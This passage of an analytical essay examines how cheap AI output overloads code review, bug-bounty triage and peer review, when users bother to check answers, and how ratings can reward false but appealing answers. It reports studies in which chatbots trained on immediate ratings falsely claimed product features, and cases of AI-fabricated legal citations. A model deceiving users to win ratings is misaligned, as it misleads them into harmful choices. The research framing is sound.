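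Wentworth replied that the lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would rarely notice such holes even if they were common. He suggested a contest for deliberately confusing code as a natural place to look for some. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell whether one lawyer has correctly found the fault in another's argument. Christiano countered that you can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objected that you can keep confirming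 and fixing flaws and still have no good reason to believe that the code does exactly what it should.

The two sides are mostly right about different claims. Christiano has the better argument about claims that a particular flaw exists, since anyone can confirm the flaw by running a working break-in. He is also largely right when many simple answers would do, as with the halting program or the comment box, because the customer can insist on one that is obviously correct. That doesn't work for a web browser, since nobody can build a useful one simple enough for its safety to be obvious. Wentworth and the commenter are right about claims that a large, finished piece of software has no flaws, because confirmed flaws are little evidence about the places where nobody has looked. Wentworth's adversary matters for ratings too, because training on ratings favors any answer that raters accept, including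 a wrong one that looks obviously right.

### When production gets cheaper

Checking can become a bottleneck even if each check takes no longer than before, because people submit more when submissions take less effort to write. Suppose a software project pays €500 for each security hole reported, and you have a hunch about one that has a one-in-fifty chance of being right. Reporting it is worth €10 to you on average. If writing the report takes a day, you probably won't bother. If an AI system can write it in five minutes, you might as well send it, and so might 49 other people with equally weak hunches. A maintainer who needs an hour to check each report will then spend 50 hours to find, on average, one real hole.

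Ma argues that science relied on the same filter. Producing a plausible paper used to take time, expertise and data, which deterred many people who had nothing to report. Reviewers can keep up only while checking all the papers takes no more time than the field has for it. The resources an AI system needs to produce a paper matter here because they affect how many papers arrive, though they are a misleading guide for a user deciding whether to delegate a task.

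### Software review

Programmers at many companies submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they go into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

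By the end, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The growth in volume and the drop in human review together imply that the number of pull requests without any human review grew about ninefold.

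People also commented less often in the reviews they still did. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the reading, since good code may need no comment. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so it seems unlikely that reviewers were reading each one as carefully as before.

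The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, as developers sometimes do after finding a problem with it, fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied only one company, whose developers had unlimited access to AI tools and chose when to start using them.

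Open-source projects show a milder change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. From early 2024 to the end of the study period, people other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for most of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", human review fell from about 50% to below 30%.

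Surveys of developers help explain the extra load. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers complained of more and longer pull requests, and of submitters who took too little responsibility for them. They said this led to tired reviewers and shallow or skipped reviews. They also found AI review tools useful, but developers who used them didn't report less trouble keeping up. Most survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a rise in volume, and also described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem. This fits the idea that the effort of writing code used to filter out newcomers, although a survey can't show how many of them would otherwise have stayed away.

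### Scientific review

The evidence from science is thinner. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI systems had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. A review takes little work to produce but much more to check, because an editor has to read the paper to know whether the criticisms are sound. Automated checks have been little help so far. In tests, software that looks for serious errors in manuscripts has missed too many of them to work as a filter.

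In October 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that often haven't been through peer review, began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. It did so because generative AI had made papers without new research results fast and easy to write. Ma also points to AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system whose developers report that one of its manuscripts beat the average acceptance threshold for human authors at a conference workshop. These cases show that papers have become easier to produce and that gatekeepers are reacting, but they don't measure how many unreliable papers have got through.

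### Security reports

Open-source maintainers have kept better count. In his *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had received twelve reports that week through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security holes, and had confirmed none of them. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, he had tried several ways to restore the filter on reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who used it, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming people publicly helped a little. In January 2026 he gave up on paying rewards. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* quotes him complaining of an "explosion in AI slop reports".

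According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop had stopped being a problem by April 2026, but the workload had grown. About 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, as in 2024 before the flood of slop, and more of the rest described genuine bugs, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In his *Daniel's week* email of May 18, 2026, Stenberg said that 18 had arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier.

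Better reports didn't lighten the load because a true report creates more work than a false one. Maintainers can close a false report once they have shown it's false. After a true one, as Stenberg lists in *The pressure*, they also have to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all this with the reporter. Most of that is repair, so curl's overload in 2026 is only partly a checking problem. HackerOne made a similar point when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid rewards for flaws in open-source software. It said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The web software project Node.js then had to stop paying rewards too because the fund had financed them, as its *Security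 Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

Bug reports didn't improve everywhere. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bug reward programs for other firms, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing. Curl had stopped offering money by then, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that rewards attract careless reports. But AI systems were also getting better at finding bugs during those months, and curl's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

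The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has also had a problem with duplicate reports. In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), Willy Tarreau (wtarreau) wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. People using AI tools also kept reporting the same bugs. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing…* explains that reporters can't see what others have sent because the list is private. A duplicate can be accurate and still take up a maintainer's time without telling them anything new.

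Confirming that a bug exists also establishes less than Christiano's argument might suggest, because it doesn't show whether the bug is a security problem. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones that reporters have wrongly labeled as security bugs. A maintainer may reproduce a bug in minutes, but deciding whether an attacker could use it requires knowing which attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand.

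Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and send a patch with the report. This shifts some of the work back to them, but it will filter out careless reports only as long as writing a plausible patch takes real effort. AI systems can write patches too, and a maintainer who receives a bad patch with a bad report has to check both.

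## When users check, and how checking changes their ratings

People often believe a chatbot's answer even when checking it would take only a minute, so the value of their ratings depends on when they check. Software maintainers, by contrast, have to look into every security report, because ignoring a real one could leave their users open to attack.

### When a check is worth making

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a user cares about the time and money at stake and nothing else. Checking an answer then pays when

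p × L × r > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. L is the loss from relying on a wrong answer, r is the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss the check prevents on average.

Say a chatbot tells you that a $20 charger, which you can't return, will work with your phone. You think there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and that if it is, you would find the mistake on the manufacturer's website eight times out of ten. Checking the website is worth 0.1 × $20 × 0.8 = $1.60. If you value your time at $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, it makes sense to spend up to 3.2 minutes on the check. If you think there is only a 2% chance of a mistake, the check is worth 32 cents, or about 38 seconds of your time, and you would probably just buy the charger.

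The cost of producing the answer doesn't appear in this condition, so a low relative checking cost is a good reason to delegate a question but isn't enough to make anyone check the answer. Suppose you ask a chatbot what year a bridge in your town opened. Finding out yourself might take two hours in an archive, while confirming the chatbot's answer takes five minutes, so the relative checking cost is about 4%. But if a wrong year would only embarrass you a little, a harm worth perhaps a dollar, then at the same p and r a check is worth 8 cents. That is about ten seconds of your time, so you wouldn't spend five minutes checking.

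People also check less as AI systems get more reliable, and for a while this can leave them acting on more wrong answers than before. Suppose the charger check takes three minutes and so costs $1.50. While the system is wrong 10% of the time, users check, catch 80% of the errors and act on a wrong answer 2% of the time. If the error rate falls to 5% and users notice, the check is worth only 80 cents. They stop checking, and now act on a wrong answer 5% of the time. This isn't foolish. Their average cost per question was $1.50 for the check plus 40 cents for the errors they missed, and now it is $1.00. But their ratings no longer depend on whether the answer was true. (Real users differ in their stakes and in how they value their time, so checking would fade gradually instead of stopping all at once.)

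The delegation model of Huang and colleagues contains a similar condition. In it, the net benefit of checking is

(share of AI answers that are wrong) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ − C_v

The last two quantities, φ and C_v, correspond to r and c above. The bracket in the middle replaces L. An employee gains b from a successful task and loses ℓ from a failed one, but finding an error doesn't guarantee the gain or prevent the loss. The employee still has to redo the task, which costs C_w and succeeds only with probability p_w. If redoing it costs more than it is worth, checking has no value even when C_v is zero. The same is true for a chatbot user who suspects that a legal answer is wrong but can't afford a lawyer.

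Huang and colleagues also let the employee choose how much effort to put into checking, with each extra bit finding fewer additional errors. With their illustrative values, and with the employee's speed and checking skill both set to 0.5, an employee whose AI system is wrong 35% of the time checks enough to find about 40% of its errors. Once the error rate falls below 12.5%, the employee stops checking. This leaves the employee better off but may leave the employer worse off, because the employer bears more of the cost of failures. Employees who overestimate the AI system's accuracy hand over even more work with too little checking. A developer that trains on user ratings is in a position like the employer's, since it benefits from users' checks but doesn't do the checking.

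Time spent on a check doesn't guarantee a high r. To show how to fit their model to data, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician agreed with an expert panel on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with an AI system. The AI system alone agreed with the panel in 36.8%. From these figures and the time the clinician took, the researchers inferred that checking the AI system's reading took about 107 seconds, compared with 172.5 seconds for reading the case unaided, and exposed only about 9% of its errors. These estimates are for one person and depend on the model being right.

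### From checks to ratings

Suppose users check a share q of the answers they rate, and that true answers, when checked, are more likely than false ones to get a good rating by a margin m. Being true then raises an answer's chance of a good rating by q × m. Users who haven't checked can react only to how the answer looks. If better presentation raises their chance of giving a good rating by s, it raises the answer's overall chance of a good rating by (1 − q) × s.

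With m = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the two effects are equal at q = 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are both 0.09. If users check more than a tenth of the answers they rate, a plain true answer beats a polished false one on average. If they check less than a tenth, the polished false answer wins. In general the two are equal when q = s / (s + m), which gives these break-even checking rates:

| Margin among checked answers (m) | Presentation effect s = 0.1 | Presentation effect s = 0.3 |
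|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 60% |

The margin m can't be larger than r, because a user who checks a false answer and misses the error will rate it like a true one. A check that exposes 80% of errors therefore gives a margin of at most 0.8. The clinician's check exposes 9% of errors, so it gives a margin of at most 0.09, and with s = 0.1 users would have to check more than half of the answers they rate.

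If an AI system can make a true answer as appealing as a false one, the true one gets higher ratings on average as long as some users check. Ratings can favor a false answer when the true one is less appealing. For example, "I couldn't find a reliable figure" looks worse than a precise number with a confident explanation, and users who haven't checked may well prefer the number.

The formula counts only the answers that people rate, and users who check may be more or less likely than others to leave a rating. Suppose users check one answer in ten. If they rate one in 100 of the answers they checked and one in 200 of the rest, q is about 18%. If those two rates are swapped, q is about 5%. The formula also counts users who already know the right answer as having checked it without any effort. Finally, it optimistically assumes that users are equally likely to check polished and plain answers.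 A polished answer looks more trustworthy, which lowers p, so users may check it less often.

### Would a few careful users be enough?

Most users may not need to check, because a company that collects millions of ratings can detect even a faint signal from the few who do. Suppose only 1% of users check, m is 0.9, and everyone else rates at random. True answers then get good ratings 0.9 percentage points more often than false ones. With a million ratings, half on true answers and half on false ones, the standard error of this difference is about 0.1 points, so the company could easily detect it.

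The argument works because random ratings cancel out. It fails if presentation shifts the ratings of the 99% of users who don't check, even slightly. If better presentation raises those ratings by two percentage points, a polished false answer gains 1.98 points from them and loses 0.9 from the users who check. It finishes about 1.1 points ahead, which is also about ten times the standard error.

If 1% of users check answers, their ratings outweigh the others' only if presentation shifts the others' ratings by less than about 0.9 points. Presentation includes wording, length, tone and formatting, so its effect seems unlikely to be that small.

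A company could give more weight to careful users' ratings, for example by counting only ratings from people who opened a source first. That would raise q among the ratings it used, though some people might open a page without reading it. It would also skew the data towards questions that people find worth checking. Users who look up drug doses but not the opening years of bridges would supply useful ratings on drug doses and almost none on bridges.

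### How often users check

Nobody has a good measurement of q, but public collections of chatbot conversations give some idea of how often users question an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to contribute them. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 exchanges in which the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it. A language model classified replies like "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" as checking, and replies that disputed the answer or proposed a different one as challenging. Users did one or the other in 28.7% of the exchanges.

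The true checking rate could be well above or below that figure. Asking "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the system that produced the answer, and a user who disputes an answer may be mistaken. But the transcripts don't record link clicks or web searches, so someone who looked up an answer in another tab and found it correct counts as having accepted it. The final answer in each conversation is also left out because no message follows it. One person reviewed samples of the labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the language model missed. People who publish or donate their conversations may also not be typical users.

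The answers rarely made checking easy. About 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out link. The software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small test, so the real share may be closer to 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with links. The original screens may have displayed sources that the saved records left out, but users still seem to have seen claims that a source exists far more often than they saw the source.

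When an answer contained a link, users were about 1.7 times as likely to check it rather than accept it, and about 1.9 times as likely to challenge it rather than accept it, after adjusting for topic, length and platform. A link makes checking easier, so we would expect more checking under the model. But chatbots may add links mostly when users ask for evidence, and those users were probably more sceptical to begin with.

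Questioning was also concentrated in a small share of conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the top tenth had a check or a challenge in more than 70% of them. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. A minority of careful users may explain the concentration, but so may conversations in which the chatbot kept making mistakes. The analysis tracked conversations rather than people, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

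Surveys also give only a rough idea of how often users check. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults from the polling firm YouGov's panel in May 2025, all of whom used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The other 947 were in between, which could mean checking nine answers in ten or one in a hundred. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) cite two surveys that suggest less checking. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

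Some survey answers fit the model. In the YouGov survey, 39% said that they double-checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. When asked where it would matter to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% named health and 42% role-playing and games. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, conducted mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 11% of respondents described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer completely if a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% if it had to be right. An answer doesn't become less likely to be true because more depends on it, so this person seems to be including L in p. Either way, they check more when a mistake would do more harm.

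Respondents to the YouGov survey averaged 3.12, near the midpoint of a five-point agreement scale, on the statement that they don't fact-check unless an answer seems obviously false. Checking only those answers saves time, but it does little to make ratings reward truth, because users don't check the false answers that look right.

### How confidence labels and other cues change checking

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of m and s. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a wrong answer, which recommended watering the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 meters per second squared instead of 2, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants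 also saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence or its sources.

On a scale from one to five, participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low confidence. Showing high rather than low confidence therefore raised belief in an answer about as much as being correct did.

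The experimenters then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, a gap of about 1.9 points. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. If the reveal counts as a perfect check and s is the 0.15-point effect of high confidence, the break-even checking rate is 0.15 / (0.15 + 1.9), or about 7%. If the check caught only half the errors, the rate would be about 14%. These estimates are crude because they mix a question about accuracy with one about trust. A confidence label is also a mild form of persuasion compared with an answer that a developer has trained to please.

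The participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, so L was zero, and in the model nobody checks when L is zero. Anyone who remembers that force equals mass times acceleration could have checked the physics answer by dividing 4 by 2. Yet the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers wasn't detectably larger for physics than for the other two topics. Some participants may not have known the formula, but others may have had no reason to use it.

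Users can also rely on signs of confidence instead of checking. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users, one said she would take "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't have to. Another expected to do less research when confidence was high. That is sensible if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but misplaced confidence discourages the checks that would expose the error.

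Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded whether people checked AI answers. They gave 192 people with university degrees but no medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Participants could open links that came with the answer or search the web in a panel on the same screen. One group saw the plain answer and opened a link on about 56% of the questions and searched on 34%. Another group, which saw the answer's reasoning split into steps with an uncertainty score for each, opened a link on 32% and searched on 25%.

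Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. If so, the scores didn't make those judgments more accurate, since both groups gave the right answer about 65% of the time. Accuracy also didn't fall noticeably despite the large drop in checking, which suggests that many of the checks had revealed little. One participant verified carefully and felt very confident, but got only half the questions right.

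The group that saw the plain answer agreed with the AI system on 83% of questions when it was right and 52% when it was wrong, a gap of 31 points. Between 56% and 90% of their responses involved a link or a search, depending on how much the two overlapped. If participants who did neither couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap among those who checked was between 34 and 56 points. On hard questions, a margin of around 0.5 seems more realistic than 0.9, although agreeing with an answer isn't the same as pressing thumbs-up.

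A third group saw the answer with the AI system's least certain words highlighted in red. Agreement with the AI system rose from 67% to 73%, even though the highlights drew attention to uncertainty. This suggests that presentation affects users who don't check.

Both experiments changed what people saw but not how much work a check took, so they don't directly test the effect of c. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) varies c in a simulation of people reading search results, some of them written by AI. Each simulated user has limited effort, which falls with every check and partly recovers between sessions. They accept, verify or discard each result based on their trust in the source, the stakes and the effort they have left. They verified 34.5% of the results, compared with 70.2% when effort was unlimited. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't evidence about what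 real users do. But the simulation includes fatigue, which the inequality leaves out. A user who has just checked three answers may be too tired to check a fourth, even if the fourth matters more.

### Invented legal citations

Lawyers who use AI systems to draft court filings sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Biswas and Lin recall *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a federal court in New York sanctioned attorneys for submitting court decisions that an AI system had made up. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute describes a more recent case in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). In spring 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found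 them.

Checking that a case exists is among the easiest checks, since a lawyer with access to a legal database can simply search for the citation. Suppose this takes two minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $600 an hour, so each check costs $20. Finding a genuine case that supports the argument might take an hour, which makes the relative checking cost about 3%. If a fabricated case would cost the lawyer $50,000 in penalties and lost business, and the check always exposes it, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fabrication is more than 1 in 2,500.

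By that reckoning almost any lawyer should check, so the ones who didn't must have estimated p or L differently. Frey points out that a search engine can return irrelevant sources but doesn't invent them. A lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of search engine may put the chance of a fabricated case close to zero. L can also look small inside a large firm, where an associate may assume that a partner will check the citations while the partner assumes that the associate already has. Each then sees little risk in skipping the check, even though the firm is taking a large one. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for a prestigious firm failing to make a two-minute check. Frey mentions that a federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language with traditional legal research, so whoever signs is personally exposed to the loss.

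The case counts against the idea that users will make any check that is easy compared with producing the answer. The user must also think the check is worth the effort, which depends on what they believe and what they personally stand to lose. The opposing lawyers also needed about two minutes to look up each citation. They did look them up, and they had much more to gain from it, because a fabricated case discredits the other side. But they weren't using the AI system, so the developer couldn't collect ratings from them. Any rating of the draft would have come from the lawyers who hadn't noticed anything wrong with it.

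## Ratings given before the outcome is known

The bankruptcy lawyers could have checked their citations on the day they got the draft, but some answers can't be checked until later. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether a cheap wood stain will protect a garden bench over the winter, and it says yes. Today you can only read about how other people's benches held up, but in spring you can check the answer in seconds by looking at your own. The time between receiving an answer and learning whether it was right is the feedback delay, which here is about six months. If the chatbot asks for a rating today, you can only report how you expect the bench to turn out.

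Much of that expectation comes from the answer itself. Suppose the tin doesn't mention outdoor use, and half of all benches treated with this stain peel by spring. A chatbot that points out the missing information might leave you thinking the bench has a 50% chance of surviving, while one that calls the stain fully weatherproof might leave you thinking it's 95%. If people rate answers by the outcome they expect, the second chatbot gets better ratings for the same stain. Its users may also end up with more peeling benches, because some of the first chatbot's users will have bought a different stain.

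Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the problem formally. They write the value of an answer to the user as

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is how good the first period after the conversation is for the user, r₁ is how good the second is, and so on. The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later periods count less. A user who has just finished a conversation can only estimate U from their beliefs about the world, and Liang and colleagues call this estimate the foresight value. An AI system can raise it by changing the user's beliefs, without improving what happens afterwards. A hindsight value comes from a source that the conversation can't influence, such as the outcome itself or a simulation that doesn't take the conversation as input.

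The same analysis shows how long a rater would have to wait. A rating given after n periods misses at most a share γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two answers. If each month counts 10% less than the one before (γ = 0.9), that share is still 48% after seven months and falls below 10% only after 22. If each month counts half as much (γ = 0.5), it is about 6% after four months. Raters therefore need to wait a long time to judge advice with lasting consequences, even when its first effects appear quickly.

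### An experiment with shopping advice

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on a chatbot that advises customers of an online shop. In each scenario, the shop offers three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. A table marks every feature as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot has the table, so the customer has to ask. The customer needs one particular feature and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price. In the end, the customer buys one product or nothing.

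The researchers scored a decision 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. If the product had the feature, the score was the shop's lowest price for a product with that feature, divided by the price paid. In one scenario, television A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. B cost $1,010, and its entry gave no resolution. A customer who needed 8K would score 1 for buying C and 0.77 for buying A. Buying B would presumably score −1.

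A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played customers who dealt with two shops' chatbots and then picked the service they found more satisfactory. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 such comparisons per task. In one condition, the simulated customer compared the services right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first received a simulated outcome showing whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

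The table below gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the chatbot with either PPO, which uses a reward model as in ordinary RLHF, or DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

| Method | When the customer compared the services | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
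| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate comparisons steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, because no other decision scores below zero. Training on comparisons made after the outcome raised both satisfaction and utility. But satisfaction reached only about 3.8 on the original five-point scale, compared with 4.9 after training on immediate comparisons, so a company that looked only at satisfaction would have released the worse chatbot.

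In the television scenario, the chatbot trained on immediate comparisons claimed that B had 8K resolution and could play 3D films, and the customer bought B. According to the table, B couldn't play 3D films. The chatbot trained with outcomes recommended C. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B when it recommended restaurants and online courses instead of products.

Training on the shopping data also affected unrelated tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize invented answers, Llama-3-8B judged 57% of question-and-answer items correctly before training, 50% after training on immediate comparisons and 58% after training with outcomes. The drop after immediate comparisons suggests that the model had learned something broader than how to exaggerate the features of televisions, though a few points on one test are weak evidence.

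### The same chatbots with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans and gave each a shopping scenario with a requirement to meet. Half got answers from a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate comparisons, and half from one trained with outcomes. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

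Before users knew the outcome, they rated the chatbot trained on immediate comparisons 3.74 on average and the one trained with outcomes 3.69. With about a hundred people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so the gap is within sampling error. After users learned the outcome, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, which reflects how often buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

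Participants who used the chatbot trained with outcomes also gave higher immediate ratings when they had made better purchases. The researchers found no significant relationship between immediate ratings and purchase quality for the other chatbot. So immediate ratings can carry some information about outcomes when the chatbot is mostly honest, and can lose it when training has rewarded the chatbot for raising expectations.

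### The limits of simulated outcomes

The participants weren't buying real televisions, and the researchers had assigned them their requirements. Somebody spending $1,400 of their own money might have checked the manufacturer's website first. The models were also small, and a simulated customer supplied all the comparisons used in training. To see whether the simulated customer behaved like a person, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%, it would match all ten about one time in 18.

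Simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help, because the chatbot can't influence their errors by being more persuasive. Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulating model with Llama-2-7B, the small model they were training, and PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. But simulation protects only against errors that the chatbot can't influence. If a simulator wrongly predicted that a certain diet prevents heart disease, training would reward every chatbot answer that recommended the diet. Shopping avoids this problem because the outcome follows directly from the product table, but no such table exists for diets or careers.

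Even when users see the true outcome, they see only the result of the choice they made. In one scenario, dishwashers with adjustable racks cost $950 and $770, and the chatbot trained with outcomes told the customer that only the $950 one had them. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, although the same feature was available for $180 less. Liang and colleagues call this a failure of partial hindsight. Their fuller version reveals the facts about all the options, which is easy in a simulation, but real customers rarely find out about the products they didn't buy.

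### Course evaluations and later grades

University students rate teaching before they know how well it has prepared them for later courses. Many American colleges use these ratings when deciding on promotions and tenure. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compares such ratings with students' later results at the US Air Force Academy. The academy is unusually well suited to the comparison because it assigns students to professors at random in required courses, and everyone in a course has the same syllabus and exams. In mathematics, the professors also divide up the grading so that one person grades the same question for all students.

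The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West estimated how much each introductory calculus professor raised students' results in that course and, separately, in later required courses that build on it, such as physics and aeronautics. Both effects were small, at about 0.05 standard deviations for a professor one standard deviation better than average.

Professors with better evaluations raised students' results more in the current course and less in later courses. Professors who scored a point higher on the question about how much the student had learned were 0.59 standard deviations above other professors in their effect on current results, and 0.47 below in their effect on later results. Both effects had the same signs for all six questions the paper reports. When Carrell and West ranked the professors, evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with current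 results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who came last for later results ranked sixth on evaluations.

The negative relationship is less certain than the absence of a positive one. Only three of the six negative estimates are significant at the usual 5% level. In a 2008 working paper version of the study, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that evaluations were "poor predictors" of later results. The 2010 estimates also imply a correlation of about −0.15 between a professor's effects on current and later results, but this is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

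The cause is also unclear. Professors at the academy see the exam in advance, so some may have spent more time on the material it covered and less on the underlying ideas, which would raise both grades and ratings. Carrell and West also mention that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards to make up for them. If so, the low evaluations may have been a fair judgment of the teaching, even though the later results looked good.

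### Chatbot users who report back

Some chatbot users rate an answer after acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, made value judgments for them, or taken over a personal decision, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

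The pattern reversed in some conversations that showed signs of what had happened next. In a separate sample, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to write things like "I regretted it instantly". Rated conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs had a well-below-average share of thumbs-up. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave thumbs-up more often than average. Many had acted on the belief and still held it, so people don't always discover that an answer is wrong by acting on it.

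This comparison has weaknesses. Users who return to a conversation may do so mainly because something went wrong, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell which answer the user was judging. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not much change the share of flagged behavior, so a reward model doesn't always fully reproduce the bias in raw thumbs ratings.

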